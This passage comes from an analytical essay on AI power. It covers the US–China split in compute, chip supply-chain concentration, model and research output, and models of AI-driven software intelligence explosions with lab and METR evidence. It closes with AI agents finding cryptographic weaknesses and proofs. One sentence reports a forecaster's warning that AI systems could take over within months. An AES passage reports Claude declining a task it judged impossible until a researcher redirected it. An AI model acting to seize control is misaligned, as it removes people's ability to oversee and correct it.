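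Bostrom's six races also have a bias in the other direction, because a gap between first and second can be measured only if somebody comes second. The United States landed people on the Moon in 1969 and no other country has done so since, so that lead stands at 57 years and would more than double the average if included. The first American stealth aircraft entered service in 1983, and no other country fielded a stealth fighter of its own until the 2010s. On the other hand, Bostrom notes that at least two countries had radar within a couple of years of its introduction, and he left it out because he could not pin down the months. Five of his six technologies concern nuclear weapons or the rockets that could carry them, which the Soviet Union was determined to match, whereas it gave up on landing people on the Moon. A short gap in his table may reflect how badly the second country wanted the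 technology more than how easy it was to copy.

Cases chosen for their outcome are even worse evidence. Many arguments about technological advantage cite the Spanish conquistadors because they won, but few mention the expeditions that failed with the same steel and horses. A fairer sample would start from inventions, including unremarkable ones, and follow each to see who gained. Comin and Hobijn come closest to this, but their data show only when countries began to use a technology, not whether anyone gained power from others' delay in adopting it.

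## Who holds the computing power, models and researchers

The United States probably has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power, far more than Britain's share of the world's manufacturing at its industrial peak. But China publishes more papers on AI and educates more of the top researchers than the United States does, and Taiwan makes 92% of the most advanced processors.

### Computing power

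The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) gives the most widely quoted estimate. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15% and the rest of the world had 10%. A cluster is a group of chips connected to work on the same task. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, attributes the American share largely to the big technology companies, most of which are American. Germany, Japan and France, which used to lead in scientific supercomputing, now have very little of this computing power.

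The 75/15 split between the United States and China comes from a dataset of 500 machines introduced in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, in *AI Supercomputers*, estimate that the dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's computing power. Some companies disclose far more than others, and the Chinese entries are anonymous and rounded. Pilz and colleagues still think the overall distribution is about right. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese totals as minimums because so little information about China's clusters is public.

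Newer estimates count chips rather than clusters. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and production data to estimate that 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China made itself. *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, from the investment newsletter Banyan Hill, breaks down Epoch AI's American figure by year, with the share at 60 to 63% from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. China received 18% of the chips but less than 10% of the computing power because its chips were weaker on average.

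Smuggling makes customs records less reliable. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI estimates that the chips smuggled into China through 2025 had the combined peak speed of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100s. Its median estimate is 660,000, or about a third of all the computing power China had.

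Shares of computing power can change quickly because the total grows so fast. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. At that rate, 60% of all the AI computing power ever sold was sold in the past year (1 − 1/2.5 = 0.6). A country that bought no chips for a year would keep only 40% of its former share, even if all its chips still worked. Measuring computing power by peak speed also understates recent growth in what the chips can do, because AI agents depend heavily on memory and on the connections between chips. The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold.

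Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, cooling equipment and company disclosures to estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, holds 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which implies that Colossus 2 holds about 1.2 million. Epoch AI expects Horinger to grow to 141,000 by early 2028, about an eighth of Colossus 2's current capacity.

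### Location, ownership and control

A data centre can be in one country, belong to a company from a second and run programs for a customer from a third. This is partly why estimates of China's computing power differ.

| Measure of computing power | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the 500 largest known clusters, 2025 | 75% | 15% |
| Destination of chips supplied since 2022 | 72% | about 10% |
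| Ownership at the end of 2025 | 71% (five companies alone) | just over 5% |

The ownership figure for China, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, excludes smuggled chips. If these make up a third of China's total, including them would raise its share from 5% to about 7.5%. The five American companies are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, and each of the largest owns more than all Chinese companies combined.

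Owners of AI chips often rent them out. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most developers of frontier models do not own the chips they use. Chinese companies rent many chips abroad, particularly in Southeast Asia. The newsletter ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips made up a fifth of China's computing power in November 2026, and a third of what China could use to train its most advanced models. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports a similar proportion from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which estimated that China had access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents, about a million of them through foreign cloud services.

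Pacific Forum, a foreign policy research institute, describes a large data centre in Malaysia that the Malaysian company YTL and the Chinese company GDS developed with Nvidia's chips. It names Sea, a Singaporean company with some Chinese shareholders, as one of the customers. In a count by location, all of the centre's computing power is Malaysian. Malaysia's government can regulate the site or cut off its electricity, and the United States can refuse to license more chips, but the customers decide what the chips compute. Similarly, if a Chinese company rents chips from an American owner in Virginia, those chips count as American by both location and ownership. An American rule issued in November 2026 to restrict rentals abroad instead classifies customers by the nationality of their ultimate parent company.

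The United States leads China in computing power by five to one when measured by the location of known clusters, and by about seven to one when measured by the destination of chips. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports an Institute for Progress estimate of roughly sixteen to one for the computing power used in training. Forecasts based on "America's lead in compute" can therefore start from ratios that differ by a factor of about three.

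### The supply chain for chips

The United States could not make its AI chips alone. Nvidia designs most of them, but TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan with machines from the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of equipment that prints circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. According to the United Nations panel, each of the three companies has at least 80% of the world market for its step in the process.

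Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, put the steps on a single scale with data from July 2026. The scale is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which competition authorities use when they assess mergers. It squares each participant's share of the market and adds up the squares:

index = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of companies' market shares and multiplying the total by 10,000. A monopoly scores 10,000, and four companies with a quarter of the market each score 2,500. American authorities consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800. TSMC does about 90% of advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into a finished AI chip, so its share alone gives 10,000 × 0.9², or 8,100. The other 10% could add at most 100 points, and Akimitsu leaves such remainders out. A market split equally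 among 1.2 companies would have the same score, a figure found by dividing 10,000 by the index.

| Step | Largest share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | 19% (one company) | 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three companies) | 1,410 |
| Chip design software | 74% (three companies) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 57% (one company) | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
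| EUV machines | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 |
| Cobalt refining | 79% (China) | 6,241 |
| Rare-earth processing | 90% (China) | 8,100 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 |

Akimitsu concludes that concentration rises upstream, from the models towards the raw materials, while most public debate is about the models. Part of this rise comes from a change of unit, because the table measures concentration among companies as far as EUV machines and among countries after that. Akimitsu gives an index of about 490 for the companies and institutes that developed frontier models in 2025. By country, the index for those models is about 4,000, well above the 2,584 for copper refining, because China released 48% of them and the United States 41%. The chip steps can be compared with one another more safely because they all use companies, and concentration rises very steeply from cloud computing to packaging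 and EUV machines.

China's weakest point in this chain is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make essentially all of it, and export controls limit what China can buy. Epoch AI estimates that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and will get 9 times as much computing power out of each gigabyte. Together, these differences would put Huawei's output of computing power at about 1% of Nvidia's, compared with just under 4% in 2026.

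China has the strongest position in minerals. It could do more harm by withholding a cheap mineral than by raising its price. If gallium made up a thousandth of a chip's cost, doubling the price of gallium would make the chip only 0.1% more expensive, but refusing to sell it could stop production. China banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024. According to Akimitsu, though, China's position depends more on refineries than on geology. China refines 79% of the world's cobalt but has only 1.3% of the reserves. Western plants refine about a third of the world's alumina, from which gallium comes, but recover almost none of the gallium. Other countries could build the missing plants within years if they were willing to pay more than the Chinese price. Creating a second supplier of EUV machines would be much harder, since ASML took decades to develop its own.

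### Models

Whether the United States or China produces more leading AI models depends on which models are counted. The United Nations panel reports that in 2025 American institutions produced 59 notable models, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. Private companies made 91% of these models. Akimitsu uses a larger Epoch AI sample of 164 frontier models from the same year, in which China leads the United States by 79 to 68.

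These counts depend on how well known or how large a model must be to qualify, and neither count gives extra weight to better models. A laboratory that releases six versions of an average model can add more to its country's total than one that releases only the best model. The best American models are still some months ahead of the best Chinese ones.

Usage figures also depend on what they count. Chinese models, most of them open-weight, handled about 66% of the activity on OpenRouter in July 2026, and American models about 33%. OpenRouter is a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models, and cheap models do well there. Its figures exclude people who use ChatGPT directly. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the chatbot of the Chinese company ByteDance has about 380 million users a month, while ChatGPT has more than twice that many a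 week.

### Money and researchers

The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, expects the largest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, roughly 2% of US economic output. It estimates worldwide spending on AI data centres, including by governments, at almost $1 trillion.

Heffernan cites two comparisons of American and Chinese investment in AI. Goldman Sachs projected that five American companies would spend $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, and that China's four major companies would spend $102 billion (about 7 to 1). Stanford University's AI Index put private investment in AI in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China (23 to 1). The ratios differ partly because private investment figures do not fully capture Chinese state funds. The spending ratio is probably the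 better guide to who can build data centres, and it is close to the seven-to-one ratio in chip deliveries. China's AI companies also have less income to reinvest. According to Epoch AI, the six leading ones earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI.

Good data on researchers are scarcer and older. 80,000 Hours reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and that more and more of them stay there to work. The best-known count comes from MacroPolo, an American think tank, which studied researchers who published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Among the top fifth of these researchers, the share with a first degree from China rose from 29% in 2019 to 47% in 2022. Over the same period, the share working in the United States fell from 59% to 42%, while the share working in China rose from 11% to 28%. The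 United States was still the largest employer in 2022, but it relied heavily on people educated in other countries.

Conference authors are an imperfect sample of the people who matter most for frontier AI. Companies keep much of their work secret, so some of their best engineers publish little or nothing.

### Scientific papers

*Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) tracks AI papers from eleven countries and the European Union using OpenAlex, an open database of research. It divides credit for each paper among countries according to their share of its authors. If four of a paper's six authors work in the United States, one in China and one in France, the United States gets four-sixths of the credit and the others get one-sixth each.

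| Share of the world's AI papers | 2000 | 2010 | 2015 | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 4.9% | 28.7% | 17.0% | 20.6% | 35.9% |
| United States | 27.6% | 14.9% | 15.6% | 18.5% | 12.0% |
| European Union | 29.5% | 23.0% | 23.2% | 17.3% | 12.4% |
| India | 1.1% | 3.6% | 8.2% | 8.4% | 9.8% |

The American and European shares more than halved, but the total number of papers grew, so neither necessarily published fewer. China lost more than a third of its share between 2010 and 2015 before it pulled ahead of everyone else.

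AI publishing has become more concentrated since the mid-2010s. On the index that Akimitsu uses, concentration among the largest producers of papers rose from 1,948 in 2020 to 2,578 in 2025, when France, Germany and Spain are counted only as part of the EU. China's growth accounts for most of this. Hung also found no relationship between a country's share of papers and how fast it grew. This is evidence against the idea that leading in research helps a country extend its lead, at least for the years before AI systems did much of the research. The United States and the EU together published 57% of all AI papers in 2000, but their share has since fallen.

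China does especially well among highly cited papers. Hung counts a paper as high-impact if its citations per year put it in the top quarter of the field. In 2025 China had about 48% of the high-impact papers from the countries in the study and 38% of all their papers, while the United States and the EU each had a slightly smaller share of high-impact papers than of all papers. China's share of high-impact papers may be raised by its large number of researchers, since researchers often cite colleagues in their own country. OpenAlex also lists authors' institutions for only about half of all AI papers, and the 2025 figures are provisional.

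### Why different countries lead in different inputs

If each country counts as one participant and the EU counts as a country, the index is about 5,850 for the known computing clusters, about 4,100 for the UN panel's notable models and about 1,700 for scientific papers.

Papers are spread across the most countries because a country can produce them with universities and trained people, and China's government has deliberately expanded academic research. Large computing clusters require tens of billions of dollars and permission to buy chips that contain American technology. Studies that Hung cites found that the most-cited researchers in the United States were the most likely to leave universities for technology companies, whose work often does not appear in academic databases. Part of the American decline in published research may therefore reflect researchers moving to private laboratories,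 which have the computing power.

A lead in papers also gives its holder less of an advantage than an equal lead in chips, because anyone can read the papers. An engineer in California with a hundred thousand chips can use them to test ideas from a Chinese paper. A chip can do only one job at a time, and its owner can refuse to share it. Researchers fall somewhere in between, because each can work for only one laboratory at a time but can move to another and take most of what they know with them.

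## AI that speeds up AI research

Chips can run copies of a capable AI model that do some of the work of AI researchers. If those copies find ways to make models better or need less computation, the same chips can do more research. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion*, ask whether this feedback could accelerate progress without matching growth in hardware, an outcome they call a software intelligence explosion. Software here means everything about an AI system except the chips, including its training methods, its data and the code that runs it.

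Suppose a laboratory's chips can run 10,000 copies of its best model. The copies write code, run experiments and find a change that halves the computation needed to run a model of that quality. The laboratory can now run 20,000 copies on the same chips, or it can keep 10,000 and use the freed computation to make each copy smarter. Either way, it has more research capacity for finding the next improvement. But that improvement will probably be harder to find, because researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first. Progress accelerates only if the extra research capacity outweighs the extra difficulty.

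### The condition for acceleration

Eth and Davidson compare these two effects with a standard model from the economics of growth:

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is software performance, or how much useful AI work a given set of chips can do. R is the amount of research work, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. With λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress only about 1.5 times. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find as the software gets better.

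If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, R grows in proportion to A, because software that is twice as good can run twice as many researchers. Putting A in place of R gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

The growth rate therefore rises as software improves if λ is larger than β. Eth and Davidson call the ratio r = λ/β the returns to software R&D. It is the number of times software performance doubles when total research input doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of software performance brings in enough extra research to produce more than one further doubling, and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, progress slows.

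The table shows one case on each side of the threshold. In both, λ = 0.6 and the first doubling takes three months. Each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

| Time needed | r = 1.5 (β = 0.4) | r = 0.75 (β = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 3 months | 3 months |
| Fifth doubling | 1.7 months | 5.2 months |
| Tenth doubling | 0.9 months | 10.4 months |
| All ten doublings | 17 months | 61 months |

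Ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times better, would take 30 months if r were exactly 1. Even in the slower case, AI researchers could make faster progress than people did for a while, but the boost would fade. In the faster case, the formula gives infinitely good software after 23 months, which is impossible, so Davidson and Houlden (2025) assume in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* that r falls as software approaches the limit of what the chips can do.

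Researchers estimate r from the history of software. If research input doubled every two years over a long period while software performance doubled every year, r would be 2. Both papers rely heavily on estimates that Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024, as Davidson and Houlden acknowledge. Those estimates include about 0.8 for a chess program and about 1.4 for computer vision, which fall on either side of the threshold. For AI research as a whole, Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. If r is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range on a logarithmic scale, the chance that it exceeds 1 is about 58%.

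They also estimate that software progress would become 2 to 32 times faster as soon as AI could do all AI research, before any feedback from the improved AI speeding up research further. Combining these ranges, they estimate about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one.

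The historical estimates of r have a weakness that affects all of these results. Laboratories gained computing power for experiments while they were hiring researchers, so some of the progress the estimates attribute to researchers may have come from the extra chips.

### Two laboratories six months apart

Suppose two laboratories have equal numbers of chips and follow the same path, but the second starts six months after the first. The next table shows how many times better the leader's software is than the follower's in each of the two cases above.

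| Months since the leader started | r = 1.5 | r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 2.8 |
| 18 | 47 | 2.4 |

The leader stays six months ahead throughout. Its capability lead grows about tenfold in a year above the threshold and shrinks by about a third below it. Even at month 18 of the faster case, the follower will match the leader's current capabilities six months later, so the leader would have to turn its advantage into something more lasting within that time.

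A leader with more chips could also lengthen its time lead. With λ = 0.6, a laboratory with twice as many chips as its rival progresses about 1.5 times as fast at each stage. If the two start together with r = 1.5, and the larger one needs 17 months for ten doublings, the smaller one needs 26. With seven times as many chips, roughly the American advantage over China in chip deliveries, the leader would be about 3.2 times as fast. Ideas that spread from the leader to the follower would shorten the lead.

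### What the companies have measured

No company has automated all of its AI research, so the evidence available in late 2026 is about partial automation. Most of that evidence comes from the companies themselves.

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

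These success rates are estimates that depend on OpenAI's own models. OpenAI explained in an earlier *Research acceleration* report, from September 2026, that it used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. People had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The company also warned in November that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate (Infobae, *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad*, 2026). If they learned to delegate the tasks that agents are good at, the success rate would rise even if the agents did not improve.

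The amount of work that agents do has grown faster than their success rate. In October, OpenAI's agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day, 11 times as much as in May. But they contributed few of the main ideas. OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Some researchers who worked on the first stage of training for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, said they had developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights.

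In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from under 1% in February. Infobae explains that Claude leads a task if it can do most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. None of the tasks that Anthropic measured ran without supervision. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, so the figure would be too high if they overrate Claude's work.

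To measure how much faster their models are improving, which the success rates and the 26% don't show, both companies use versions of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. OpenAI's version rose by 16.4 points a year from August 2025, compared with 14 points a year in Epoch AI's own estimate since late 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com. That is about 17% faster, though most of the period came before the surge in agent use.

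#### An outside assessment of Anthropic

The only detailed outside estimate is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, examined internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

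METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If 80% of the extra 0.9 came from AI, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Both numbers are uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the data gave speed-ups of 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

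Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. In a separate review, METR concluded that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* (2026).

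Anthropic's improvement may also have other causes. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* pointed out that OpenAI's models had also started to improve about twice as fast in 2024. OpenAI had just introduced reasoning models, trained to work through a problem before answering, and coding agents were still too weak to explain the change. The improvement of Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, so the company may have benefited from the same method a year later. The data are sparse, but in both cases the pace seems to have doubled once and then stayed steady, whereas a self-reinforcing loop should make it keep rising.

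METR agrees that something other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but it thinks AI had become the main cause a year later. Its data include unreleased models, which nostalgebraist could not see. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) summarises an analysis in which the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the improvement.

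Whatever the cause, OpenAI doubled its pace first and took the lead, but Anthropic caught up after speeding up about a year later.

Naam also argues that tests exaggerate what AI can do in a real laboratory. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Forecasts based on test scores imply tasks more than 30 times as long. But agents can be useful at much lower success rates, because a researcher can run several at once and discard the failures. If three independent attempts each had a 46% chance of success, at least one would succeed 84% of the time. In practice, agents often fail for the same reason, and somebody has to check which attempt worked.

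### Whether experiments limit the loop

Researchers have to test their ideas, and most tests in AI research need chips. If the chips are already busy, adding researchers may only make the queue for experiments longer. AI systems that do research also take up chips that could otherwise be running experiments.

A simple calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that a fraction w of a project's time goes on waiting for experiments, and that AI does the rest of the work s times as fast as people. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

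1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

If experiments take up half of a project's time and AI makes the rest of the work ten times faster, the whole project goes only 1.8 times as fast. Even if the rest took no time at all, the project would only go twice as fast. This may help explain why staff at Anthropic feel much more productive than the company's progress would suggest. Users of its best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (2026). METR, which collected these answers through informal polls and interviews, considers them very weak evidence.

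Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient. A laboratory with a fixed number of chips can therefore run more experiments as its software improves, and w need not stay at one half. Training runs that now take months could also become shorter. Better researchers can save computing power by choosing more informative experiments, finding bugs before a run starts and stopping failed runs early.

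Efficiency gains let a laboratory test more ideas if small experiments can predict what will happen in large models. If an idea needs a test at the full scale of the latest model, the laboratory may use the gain to make that model more capable, and the number of tests stays the same. Whitfill and Wu examined this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, researchers could easily replace computing power. When they allowed for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, the two became complements, so more of one was of little use without more of the other. Both versions fitted the data well enough that the paper did not settle the question.

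Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, which is below most public estimates. METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. These statements are strong evidence that models can improve a great deal without ever-larger training runs.

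However, they are weaker evidence that researchers can make progress without more chips, because the computing power used to train a finished model is separate from that used to discover how to train it. If a company ran thousands of experiments to find a much more efficient method, the method would still count as algorithmic progress. Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published figures showing steep progress in the first stage of training in 2026. OpenAI attributed the progress mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* (2026).

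OpenAI's other disclosures suggest that both chips and research labour are scarce. In August 2026 the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the computing power used for one type of training on Astra models fell by 59% in a week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power, so researchers evidently had other experiments waiting. In November, OpenAI reported a survey that asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These trades were hypothetical, but the answers suggest that the researchers did not see computing power as the only limit on their work.

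A shortage of chips probably weakens the loop at the moment without stopping it. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck to further progress over the next 12 months, but has little confidence in that conclusion. Eth and Davidson's model describes a laboratory whose supply of chips stays fixed while its AI researchers multiply, and none of these measurements comes from such a laboratory.

What limits AI research also affects who could gain a lasting lead. If the main limit is the computing power needed for experiments, the advantage goes to whoever has the most chips, which for now means a few American companies. If software can improve quickly on a fixed number of chips, a smaller group with an excellent model would have a better chance of getting ahead, and so would a rival that stole such a model.

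### When AI might do all AI research

Forecasts of when AI will automate coding have changed quickly. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario in which this happened in 2027. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* reported that the group pushed its forecasts back by about three years in December 2025, and that Kokotajlo's estimate was now "around 2030". A few months later, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines this as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

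The group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 shortened the forecasts again. All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a great deal. That milestone is more demanding than the Automated Coder. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

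The new dates depend mainly on the evidence that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, so any doubt about METR's estimate also applies to the forecast. In *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He notes that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can move the expected date a long way. The two cases above show the same sensitivity, since ten doublings took 17 months in one and 61 in the other, although both values of r lie well within Davidson and Houlden's range.

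Other forecasts are similar. OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher working under human supervision by March 2028. Pachocki expects that AI-driven research could bring many basic advances in training in quick succession "as soon as 2027". Paul Christiano, who doubted in 2014 that a small group could outpace everyone else, now predicts very rapid progress very soon. He also warns that AI systems themselves could take over within 6 to 12 months.

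## AI agents and laboratories working on other sciences

A company that uses AI to improve AI can test most ideas on its own chips. In other sciences, checking an idea may take a proof, a simulation or months of laboratory work. Most of the best-known discoveries AI agents made in 2026 came from mathematics and cryptography, where a computer can do much of the testing.

### How a group of agents does research

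In an AI research network, agents repeatedly propose ideas, test them, share the results with one another and decide what to try next. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two such projects. Both used Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic offered only to vetted organisations.

One project used several AI agents to attack HAWK, a candidate for a new American standard for digital signatures, which let a computer confirm who sent a message. The agents read the published research, ran calculations and exchanged messages. One agent dismissed the idea that eventually worked as infeasible, another found a way to use it, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed. The agents then ran the whole attack to confirm that it recovered keys. It reduced the expected work of breaking the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of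 about 67 million. The agents needed about 60 hours to find this weakness, which experts had missed in two years of review. The researcher in charge was not a specialist in this kind of cryptography and mostly managed the project.

The other project looked for weaknesses in AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. Here the agents struggled to choose what to try. Claude at first declined to look for a better attack because it judged one impossible, and later it proposed switching to a different cipher. A researcher sent a few short messages telling it to stay with AES and look for something worth publishing. After about a week, Claude had found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. The attack works only on a weakened AES with seven of the usual ten rounds of scrambling, and even there it is far from practical.

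### What a cheap attempt is worth

This kind of research is attractive partly because each attempt costs so little. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written for Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, describes a hypothetical search for a faster way to factor large numbers. The widely used RSA encryption is secure only because it is hard to factor a large number, which means finding the primes that multiply to it. Six mathematicians who each earn $20,000 a month might produce one promising approach a year, for roughly a million dollars. AI agents can generate and test a thousand approaches in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars, which is 30 cents per approach if the total is $300.

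Nearly all of the thousand will fail, but that may not matter. The average cost of a success is

(cost of an idea + cost of testing it) / chance that the idea works

If testing is almost free, 30-cent ideas cost less per success than million-dollar ideas, even when they are three million times less likely to work. This advantage shrinks quickly as tests become more expensive.

| Cost of testing one idea | How much less likely to work the AI's ideas can be and still break even |
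|---|---|
| Almost nothing | 3.3 million times |
| $1,000 | 1,000 times |
| $100,000 | 11 times |

This is why Generous and colleagues limit their argument to problems whose solutions are easy to check. Their other examples are the design of shaped explosive charges and new ways to identify undersea vehicles. The calculation also assumes that the ideas really differ, but agents' attempts often fail for the same reason.

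The successes of 2026 cost far more than a few hundred dollars. Anthropic estimates that the HAWK and AES attacks each took about $100,000 of model use, a tenth of the cost of the hypothetical human team. Two researchers then spent nearly a month verifying the AES attack, which would add $40,000 at the salaries in the factoring example.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. An AI can therefore convince experts that its proof is valid even when the proof is too long for any person to read. AI has helped solve hundreds of long-standing mathematical problems since September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*.

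The most famous of these is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof on 20 November after about six weeks of work with Claude. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he used an internal version of the model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Lean specialists certified it the next day, and a mathematician at the University of Waterloo repeated their checks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

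In an account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says that he chose the approach and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. The approach combined two ideas that had worked together in a simpler setting. In August, Anthropic had reported that Claude could not resolve the hypothesis but had produced a smaller result about the same mathematical function. The full proof came about three months later.

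OpenAI used an unreleased model to prove that pure Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the carriers of the strong nuclear force, has a sound mathematical basis in four dimensions. The version written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, runs to about a million lines. On 10 November, a committee of five outside physicists confirmed that this version corresponded to the problem. They also had a 1,147-page version in ordinary mathematical language, but said they "do not claim to fully understand" it, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The proof builds on techniques that the mathematical physicist Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, thinks ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s.

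Some physicists doubt the many news reports that OpenAI's proof solves half of the Millennium Prize problem on Yang–Mills theory. The blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* points out that the official problem statement excludes existence proofs that establish too little about the theory's properties, and argues that this proof is one of them. Lean cannot settle the dispute, which is about how significant the theorem is, not whether the proof is valid.

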